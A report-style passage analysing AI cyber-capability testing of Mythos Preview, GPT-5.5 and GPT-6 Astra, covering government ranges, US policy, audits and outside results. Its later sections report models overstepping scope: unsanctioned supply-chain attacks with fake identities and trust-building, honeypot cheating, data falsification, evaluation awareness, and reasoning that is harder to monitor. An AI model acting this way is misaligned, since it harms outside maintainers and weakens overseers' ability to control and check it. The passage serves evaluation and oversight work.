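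A model's score on a test with a token budget is a minimum, because an attacker who can pay for more tokens could do better. At Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview, an attempt that used 100 million tokens would cost $2,500 if all were input and $12,500 if all were output, before any discounts. A criminal gang could afford that for a valuable target, and a hostile state could afford many times more.

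AISI publishes its findings at the end of testing, sometimes long after the model has gone on sale. Its report on GPT-6 Astra came out on 1 December 2026, 89 days after OpenAI released the model. AISI may have given its findings to OpenAI and ministers much sooner, but a hospital deciding in September how far to believe OpenAI's warning could not have used the report.

### What AISI's simulated networks measure

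Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, while a real intruder has to move through many machines and recover from mistakes. AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to measure these abilities. It imitates a company's network and divides an attack into 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

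AISI counts how many steps a model completes in each attempt, so a model that gets most of the way still earns credit. AISI gives the leading models only ten attempts, which makes the number of complete attacks an unsteady measure. A model with an even chance of finishing the range on each attempt would finish it three to seven times in about 89% of sets of ten. Two equally skilled models could easily differ by two or three complete attacks, and the average number of steps is less affected by chance.

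AISI encountered a drawback of dividing an attack into a chain on a second range, Cooling Tower, which covers operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment). A model that gets stuck in the office part of the network never reaches the industrial part, so a low score does not show that it is bad at attacking industrial systems.

AISI also acknowledges that the ranges it used to test Mythos Preview were easier targets than real networks. They had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Success on The Last Ones cannot show that a model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold, because the threshold's condition for carrying out a whole attack requires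 hardened targets.

AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, comes closer to that condition. Its designers made a threat model, studying who might attack the network and how, and had the security of the design reviewed. They did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Unlike in The Last Ones, the testers do not know whether an attack exists, so a failure could mean either that the model lacks skill or that the network has no way in. A success is much better evidence than one on The Last Ones, because the model has found a weakness that the designers and reviewers missed.

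Zero Energy's hardened design addresses the complaint that the older networks were built to be broken into. It does not by itself address the other complaint, that the tests lack defenders who notice an intruder and respond. AISI said in April that its future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time incident response.

Private firms contribute to government testing. In a statement published in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI thanks the security company for designing and building the ranges used in its research on multi-step attacks. SpecterOps also sells dozens of ready-made ranges to other customers. AISI still chooses the tests and reports the results, but it has had to buy some of the expertise needed to build the tests.

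### CAISI and its agreements with developers

The American system, like the British one, began with voluntary agreements. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so it now has agreements with the best-known American developers of advanced closed models.

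Under the agreements, CAISI can evaluate a model before and after its release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and testers can work in classified facilities. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

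Forty evaluations in 21 months is about two a month, a respectable rate for a small office. But NIST did not list the models or say how many of the evaluations concerned hacking, so the total is little guide to how thoroughly CAISI examined any one model.

CAISI's roles as a tester of companies' models and a partner to those companies could also conflict. The commerce secretary made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and its agreements are meant to lead to "voluntary product improvements". Because CAISI depends on companies' goodwill for access, it has some reason not to embarrass them. It has less reason to spare Chinese developers, and Budd valued its work on DeepSeek partly because that work steered American businesses away from Chinese models. These incentives don't make CAISI's measurements wrong, but being a government body doesn't guarantee that it is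 neutral.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a new system for testing models' cyber abilities. In outline the system works as follows:

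1. The agencies develop a classified set of benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold on them.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether to designate it a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
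5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

Every step by the developer is voluntary, and the order expressly says it cannot be read as the basis for a compulsory licence. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that the 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, and that the public release may come later. The government could therefore see a model earlier than a simple pre-release test would allow.

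The length of the window was a compromise. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order shifted American testing away from CAISI and towards the intelligence agencies. The commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, is only one of the officials whom the three lead agencies must consult. The change strengthens the argument from classified knowledge, since the NSA knows more about state hacking than a standards office does, but it is a setback for publication. A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had reined in CAISI, and on 26 June Budd wrote about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. He supported the NSA's role but asked the administration to let CAISI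 keep publishing as far as possible, because other researchers build on its results.

The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to check reported software flaws and coordinate patch distribution. This would help get flaws found in testing fixed, which a published warning cannot do alone. Latham & Watkins noted that the order left open how the clearinghouse would share data and whether participants would be protected from liability.

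### What the administration has disclosed

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials showed the framework to more than ten companies but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended those meetings or heard about them.

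According to people cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government's testing framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the review, the government must keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict who can use it and log their access in detail. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge. The government encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions.

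The framework excludes open models and explicitly does not restrict them after release, which is a serious gap for cyber risk. Mitchell (2026) reported in the Daily Signal that officials were considering whether to include them. The government can still test open models once they are public, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, but by then attackers have them too.

The administration has withheld the threshold, the list of covered models and the names of the trusted partners, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The order explains some of this secrecy, since it classifies the benchmarks. A published set of hacking tests could help attackers, and developers could train models to do well or badly on it. But the order does not classify the framework. When asked about this, the White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going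 to broadcast them to everyone".

The legal advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the government's AI evaluation framework, the legal authority for it and the names of participating companies, then sued on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 9 September, a coalition of policy groups asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The suit soon produced 132 pages of records, but they were almost entirely blacked out, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

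In September the government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy over the documents, but it then declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's early November article *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remained unclear in October, including whether companies in the scheme may still share models with foreign governments. An American rule against sharing could limit what AISI can test.

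This secrecy weakens the most distinctive argument for government testing. If voters do not know the threshold, the results or even which companies take part, they cannot tell whether officials test well or whether every developer faces the same test. OpenAI's account of Astra has large gaps, but it includes a definition that readers can dispute, which they cannot do with an undisclosed federal threshold.

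Officials could publish more without revealing dangerous details. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the hacking benchmarks classified while publishing a simple test, based on computing power or capability, for which models are subject to review. Several states already define frontier models by the amount of computation used in training, so a public test based on computing power is practical. The public would then know which models the government reviews, but not the results.

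### Voluntary tests backed by pressure

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the American scheme is voluntary in name only, and that officials now decide what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when companies may release them. His main evidence is the export controls that the government placed on Anthropic's models in June and the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June but limited it to a small group at the government's request. The go-ahead for a broad launch came about 12 days later.

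The think tank is a persistent critic of the president, but OpenAI itself announced the request, and Altman called it "bad news". Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst whom Gao quotes, made much the same point from a less partisan position. She thought a company could not realistically refuse once the White House saw a national security risk in its model.

Officials can apply informal pressure unevenly, though it may appeal to people who want government tests to have consequences. The NSA belongs to the Department of War, which has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and the NSA's director decides whether Anthropic's models are covered. The agency also breaks into foreign computers for intelligence, so it may have its own reasons to keep quiet about a strong hacking tool. Conner wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory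 disclosure and court review. This power would be stronger than informal pressure and easier to challenge.

### Private audits as an alternative

Brundage and colleagues published their plan for frontier AI auditing in January 2026, before Mythos Preview or the executive order. They doubt that outsiders can rely on companies "grading their own homework", but they also think it unwise to depend entirely on governments having enough expertise and staff and acting quickly enough. They argue that greater transparency would not be enough either, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. They propose that independent private auditors examine that material and publish conclusions, as financial auditors do with company accounts.

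They define an audit as an outside party rigorously verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep access to non-public information, which can include a model's internals, details of its training, records of decisions and interviews with staff. Audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction.

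An audit is much broader than a hacking test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private firm Irregular, evaluates how well the model finds flaws in real software and carries out complete attacks, which bears directly on the capability part of OpenAI's warning. An auditor would also ask whether OpenAI had monitored the model as it said it did in August, and whether the people who approved its safeguards had seen the unfavourable results.

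The proposal has four assurance levels, based on how much an audit can prove. At the first level, which is the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, where auditors have more access, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not feasible yet, so even a thorough audit today would leave some room for a company to mislead its auditor.

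An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer changes the model or its safeguards. The plan therefore combines regular in-depth reviews, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring in between. Auditors would state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions changed.

The obvious weakness of auditing is that a developer that pays its auditor can hire a different one if it dislikes the findings. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts that prevent this, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a search for other ways to fund audits. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Some contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business from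 the plan, but this does not weaken its criticism of self-assessment.

The White House has taken up part of the idea. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an AI safety accord there (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*, Center for AI Safety newsletter). The accord mainly calls for independent audits and stronger internal controls, and its commitments are only "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 December the companies and the president's AI task force agreed to deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to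 'monitor model safety'*).

Four weeks is hardly enough time to build the system that Brundage and colleagues describe, which includes accreditation and protections for independence, though it is enough to sign a contract with an auditor. According to Gao, Google has proposed something closer to their plan, an independent body with industry backing and federal supervision that would verify voluntary audits.

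The table compares the three approaches. Its last column describes the January proposal because no developer yet undergoes such audits at the higher levels.

| | Company warning | Government test | Private audit as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the test | The developer | AISI in the UK; CAISI or the security agencies in the US | The auditor, within a standard process |
| Access | Everything, including unfinished models and training data | What the developer agrees to supply, often with safeguards reduced or off | Systems, records and staff, with more access at higher levels |
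| Timing | Any stage, including before training ends | Before or after release; up to 30 days before release to trusted partners under the US order | Regular reviews, with extra ones after releases and incidents |
| Comparability | Poor, because each company defines its own levels | Good where one body uses the same tasks and budgets | Depends on common standards among auditors |
| Publication | The developer's own account | Some reports from AISI; classified US benchmarks and threshold | Summary or redacted report for the public, full report for the board |
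| Power to stop a release | Full, if the developer chooses to use it | None for AISI; no formal licensing power in the US order, but strong informal pressure | None, though the auditor can withhold its approval |

### Limits that more testing would not remove

Even a well-run government test depends on what the developer hands over. Testers may receive an older version of a model, or receive it without the company's best supporting software, which makes it perform worse. A model can also deliberately underperform. Brundage and colleagues think no auditor can yet rule out serious deception by a company, and that would include a government tester with similar or weaker access.

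An outside team would also have at most 30 days to learn how to use an unfamiliar model, run long attacks on it and interpret the results. OpenAI needed 25 days to get from its first public suspicion about Astra to a formal finding, even with unlimited access and the people who had built the model. The outside team would probably find a dramatic ability, but it could easily miss one that appears only with better tools or a larger token budget.

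Some supporters of government testing want an approval process like the one for medicines. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the comparison is imperfect because a drug is a fixed compound, whereas a model behaves differently after further training, with different users and when connected to other systems. Experts also still disagree about which tests measure harm. A government certificate would describe one version of a model in one set-up, and people could easily mistake it for a lasting guarantee.

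### Why a developer's warning still has a use

Defenders of company warnings can accept that government tests are better evidence but still argue that tests can't replace the warnings. A developer sees a model while it is still training, often months before any government does. The developer also knows what it plans to build next, and no test of an existing model could have replaced OpenAI's December 2025 forecast.

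The gap is widest for models that a company uses internally. An unreleased OpenAI model took part in the Hugging Face break-in, so a review that starts shortly before release would have come too late. The American framework makes this worse by encouraging companies to submit nearly finished models. Until then, outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to tell them or is required by law to disclose.

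Warnings can also prompt government testing. According to Conner, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview started the process that led to the June order. If Anthropic had kept quiet until an official test confirmed its findings, the government might not have known that it needed a new test.

These replies support a developer's role in warning early, but not its claim to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. The company's commercial interest is strongest in that decision, and its head start gives it no advantage there, because the government could examine the finished safeguards too. A regulator could also require developers to give it access as soon as they suspect that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's support for mandatory testing suggests that at least one leading company could accept such a rule.

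A warning helps testers more the earlier it comes. An agency that began work on the day of OpenAI's notice about Astra would have had 27 days before the release, less than the 30 days the executive order allows.

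## Whether outside tests bear the warnings out

By December 2026 outsiders had published enough to check the main warnings about Mythos Preview and Astra. Their findings largely confirmed that the models can hack about as well as their developers said when someone directs them to. The findings gave weaker support to statements about how many well-defended systems the models can break, and partly contradicted OpenAI's account of how Astra behaves when nobody has asked it to attack anything.

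### Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding software flaws and writing exploits for them. AISI published results from outside tests the same month. It reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

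AISI then received a newer version of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by AISI, reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, the range that includes industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is harder to attribute to luck, because every earlier model had failed there.

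AISI also estimates models' "time horizon", the time a human expert would need for the longest tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above even the faster trend. These results support OpenAI's forecast of December 2025.

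AISI's tests do not show how far ahead Mythos Preview was, because AISI had too few hard tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had also limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Without that limit, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a time horizon.

In June the research group Epoch AI tried to get round this problem by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks, some of them new and still difficult, into one index. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model writes exploits, so the index supports that half of Anthropic's claim. The check is only partly independent, because developers supplied some of the scores and one of the four benchmarks that contributed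 most to the jump was Anthropic's own.

Anthropic's claim about finding flaws is harder to test. The best models had already nearly maxed out every benchmark for this skill that Epoch AI knew of, so Epoch AI instead counted recorded flaws at 21 notable organisations. The number of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the counts to grow further because organisations often record a flaw some time after finding it.

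The spike coincides with Mythos Preview, but these organisations were also searching much harder than before. Anthropic's Glasswing credits and OpenAI's Daybreak programme both added to the spending. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Researchers could test this by giving an old and a new model equal budgets on the same code and comparing what they find. Without such a test, Epoch AI judged the size of the gain unclear.

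Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a widely used library for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found issues to a "higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools.

Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. Epoch AI took the result as a sign that earlier models could already find what Mythos Preview finds. But curl may have had hardly any flaws left, in which case no tool could have done well. Mozilla's long list of fixes to Firefox suggests that curl is not typical. Neither case shows how much the new model contributed, because nobody reported what an older one would have found for the same money.

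Epoch AI did think Mythos Preview was better at judging how serious a flaw is and at avoiding false alarms, because it can often test a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it. This skill is less dramatic than the one Anthropic advertised, but it saves maintainers a lot of work. Two Anthropic partners, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, also reported that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious exploit.

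### GPT-5.5 and the difficulty of comparing warnings

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI at first found the two models almost equal. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to gentic.news. AISI had reported a score of 73% for Mythos Preview in April, so a gap of a few points on this test means little.

| Model | Expert tasks | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
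|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version AISI tested | 73%, later given as 68.6% | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Yet Anthropic had withheld its model while OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available, so anyone who judged the models by the companies' announcements would have thought their cyber capabilities were very different.

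Epoch AI traced much of the confusion to the existence of two versions of Mythos Preview. Outsiders had run some of their tests on an early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April was much stronger. The models also scored so near the maximum on several of the benchmarks first used to compare them that those benchmarks could not separate them. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend, and the stronger version of Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by four or five months of ordinary progress.

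Sceptics were therefore right that GPT-5.5 matched the version of Mythos Preview that many testers had, but it did not match the version Anthropic was warning about. Still, that version's lead of a few months hardly justifies how much more alarmed Anthropic sounded than OpenAI. Much of the difference in tone came from release policy, because Anthropic was explaining why it would not sell a model while OpenAI was introducing one that it would. The tone of a warning is a poor guide to how one company's model compares with another's, and test results are a good guide only if testers state which version they used.

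Some sceptics also noted that no cyber catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5. This is weak evidence about the model's abilities, because ordinary users got it with guardrails against hacking. It is stronger evidence that a developer can sell such a model for some weeks without disaster, which is relevant to whether Anthropic needed to withhold its own model.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

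Irregular, a private security firm, tested GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. In Irregular's main set of tests, FrontierCyber, a model must achieve a goal against current off-the-shelf software or hardware, with no planted flaw or prepared route. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, its High-rated predecessor, solved 34 (15%).

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
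|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty levels are predictions, and evidently rough ones, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. There were also only seven Elite challenges, and a model with a one-in-ten chance of solving each would still fail all seven about half the time. Astra's score of zero therefore shows that it is not good at such tasks, but it might still be able to solve some of them.

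Some challenges can be solved with a known flaw in a realistic configuration, so a solved challenge is not always a new discovery. But Astra did find several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. One, in a widely deployed open-source database, would let an attacker with network access to a server running it execute commands there and read the server's data. Another was in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, so this exploit would not have been enough to take over an ordinary browser.

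Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI reported this finding in the same system card in which it called the model Critical. The finding seems hard to reconcile with that classification, because both conditions for the Critical threshold involve hardened targets and the zero-day condition requires success against many of them.

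Whether the two conflict depends on how much protection "hardened" implies. If a hardened system is one with every available defence, Irregular's result counts against the designation. If an ordinary up-to-date browser qualifies, OpenAI's own browser and operating-system trials support it. Neither OpenAI nor Irregular published a definition precise enough to show which reading is right.

The two sets of trials may also have differed in how much help Astra got. OpenAI gave it the target's source code, up to 64 subagents (helper agents working in parallel) and a high effort setting. It barred its experts from offering ideas or steering the research, a point its 1 September post had left unclear. Astra took 29 hours to break the browser. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections and asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another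 12 hours. Read strictly, "without human intervention" might rule out that request, though a real attacker would have noticed that the first exploit failed and asked for the same thing.

Irregular's results do not contradict OpenAI's, because Astra can fail in one set of trials and succeed in another. Irregular confirmed that Astra finds zero-days in real products, but only OpenAI has reported successes against hardened ones. OpenAI withheld the names of the hardened products to protect users who had not yet installed a fix, which is sensible but prevents anyone else from checking.

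Irregular also runs CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios in which a model must plan, adapt and recover from mistakes. Developers report scores on it too, and Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular in June that the scores are comparable across companies. Mythos Preview completed 29% of its attempts and its successor Mythos 5 completed 37%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 27% and Astra 59%.

By this measure GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offered to the public, was about as good at long attacks as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had refused to offer publicly. Anthropic forecast on 2 June that many other developers would have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI, its closest rival, took about three months at most, since it released Astra on 3 September. Ten scenarios are a narrow basis for a comparison, but Astra's lead is large. It was still too early to judge the forecast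 for the other developers.

Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection. In Irregular's shorter exercises, it succeeded at evasion 52% of the time, against 51% for Sol. It scored 100% in the other two categories, attacking simulated networks and exploiting flaws. Evasion matters little where nobody is looking for intruders, but a great deal in a company with a competent security team.

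### The Zero Energy results

AISI published much stronger evidence about whole attacks on 1 December. It had consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) when building Zero Energy, its hardened network with no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over.

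GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had called Critical in September, succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is very probably higher than 78%.

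Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. That price would not deter even a minor criminal who had the model without its safeguards.

Thesis9 also cautions that AISI had disabled the safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The mistake made the network somewhat easier than AISI intended, but if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed, the mistake alone does not explain the later models' success.

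All twelve runs attacked the same network. They show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break that network, but they are little evidence of how many others it could break. If the designers overlooked one weakness, a capable model could find it every time. Outsiders would learn more from a test on a second network of equal quality than from another dozen runs on this one.

Even so, OpenAI's Critical label looks better founded in December than it did in September. A model needs to meet only one condition, and OpenAI had offered little evidence on the whole-attack condition. Astra has now succeeded in an independent test against a network that its designers had tried to secure. The main doubt is whether a network without defenders is hardened enough to count. Irregular's evasion scores suggest that a watchful security team would still have a fair chance of catching Astra, but nobody has tested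 this on Zero Energy.

The NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments without waiting for such a test, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so they can't be used to rank OpenAI against Anthropic or Google. AISI expects to test other companies' models later.

### What Astra does when nobody asks it to attack

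All of these tests measure capability, because the testers told the model to break in. Claims about conduct concern what a model does when its instructions do not call for an attack or do not permit one. A bank worried about criminals can use the capability results, but a company that plans to let Astra work unsupervised on its own systems also needs to know about the model's conduct.

OpenAI was reassuring about Astra's conduct. It said the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and "staying within its authorized scope", and listed this among the most important facts about Astra. One of its main pieces of evidence was a honeypot test, which presents a tempting target that the model is supposed to leave alone.

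OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a public set of hacking tasks, and hid a second copy of the answer elsewhere in the test system. Stealing that copy was hard, but easier than solving the assigned problem. A well-behaved model should leave it alone however often its legitimate attempts fail. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had been working on problems of this kind. At maximum effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the hidden copy in more than half of cases. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases.

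AISI designed its test after incidents in its own cyber testing. Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts, according to an AISI paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that others rely on. It opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and approached the maintainer of a real open-source project. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm.

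AISI recreated this kind of situation for Astra. It asked the model to complete a difficult hacking evaluation in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything Astra interacted with, so it could not reach a real system. AISI also turned off the classifiers that would normally block such activity. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 28 September 2026) reports that Astra attacked outside targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had.

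*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a typical run, in which Astra chose an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it and invented people to submit the code for review. Sometimes it first built trust with harmless contributions, or posted supportive comments from other fake accounts. In some runs it argued against security reviewers who had spotted the problem.

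| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's supply-chain test |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | Very hard exploit problems | Difficult hacking evaluation |
| Forbidden shortcut | Steal the answer from the test system | Attack outside software projects over the internet |
| Surroundings | Working software with a planted flaw | Simulated by other language models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol took the shortcut | 55.4% | 6.3% |
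| GPT-6 Astra took the shortcut | 0% | 29.2% |

The two tests rank the models in opposite orders, although both gave a model that was stuck on a hard task a dishonest way to complete it. Astra's training may partly explain this. During training, OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions, but it says it did not build exercises to match the honeypot. Astra may have learned to leave the test system alone without learning that strangers' software is also off limits.

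Suspicion of being tested could also push the two results in opposite directions, because a model that suspects a trap has a reason to avoid the honeypot, while one that thinks the internet around it is fake may see no harm in attacking it. In AISI's test, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it knows that nothing is real, the 29.2% considerably overstates the danger. But OpenAI noted that other companies' models had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before going out of bounds, so a model that attacks only what it believes is simulated could still attack real systems.

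The wording of the task had a large effect. When AISI reran the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, this time telling Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Astra also often asked for permission first, but AISI's set-up replied only with an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as consent, even after noting that no human had written it. A company using Astra could therefore make attacks much less likely by stating limits clearly and having a person answer the model's questions, but AISI's results suggest that some would still occur.

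### How OpenAI reported AISI's findings

OpenAI disclosed AISI's findings in its system card, published 25 days before AISI's own account. It described the malicious code, the fake identities and the attempts to win maintainers' trust. It also reported that Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

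The first of those figures, 12%, is well below the 29.2% that AISI later published, so AISI must have counted different runs or different acts. OpenAI's summary also did not include the finding that AISI put first in its own report, that Astra launched unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier models. AISI may not have finished that comparison by 3 September. Without it, a reader of the card would learn that Astra sometimes launches such attacks but would still think it an improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol in this respect.

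On 9 September OpenAI revised the alignment section. It said that it had created several of the tests only after Astra's training ended, and it explained how the honeypot test related to training and to the Hugging Face break-in. It also warned that the honeypot test covered only two planted services in unusually hard exercises. The revision made the claim more careful, but OpenAI kept the statement about authorised scope among its main points.

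OpenAI had another chance to add AISI's comparison when it updated the card on 29 September, the day after the comparison was published. The only change logged that day was a new appendix about OpenAI's personal agents.

Other evidence does favour Astra. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, gave models a simulated research task in which they could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. AISI found no sign that Astra sabotaged AI safety research. But Apollo had only three days, and in about half the samples at the highest effort setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. Apollo did not think Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were substantial evidence either way. Astra may well be better behaved than its predecessor in most respects, but AISI's hacking result is a clear exception.

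AISI's findings bear out one of OpenAI's less flattering statements, that Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. AISI found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve only those that take a person under 4 minutes. Astra also followed instructions about what to write in its reasoning in 93% of samples, up from 48%. AISI did not test whether Astra escapes monitoring in practice.

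### Which statements held

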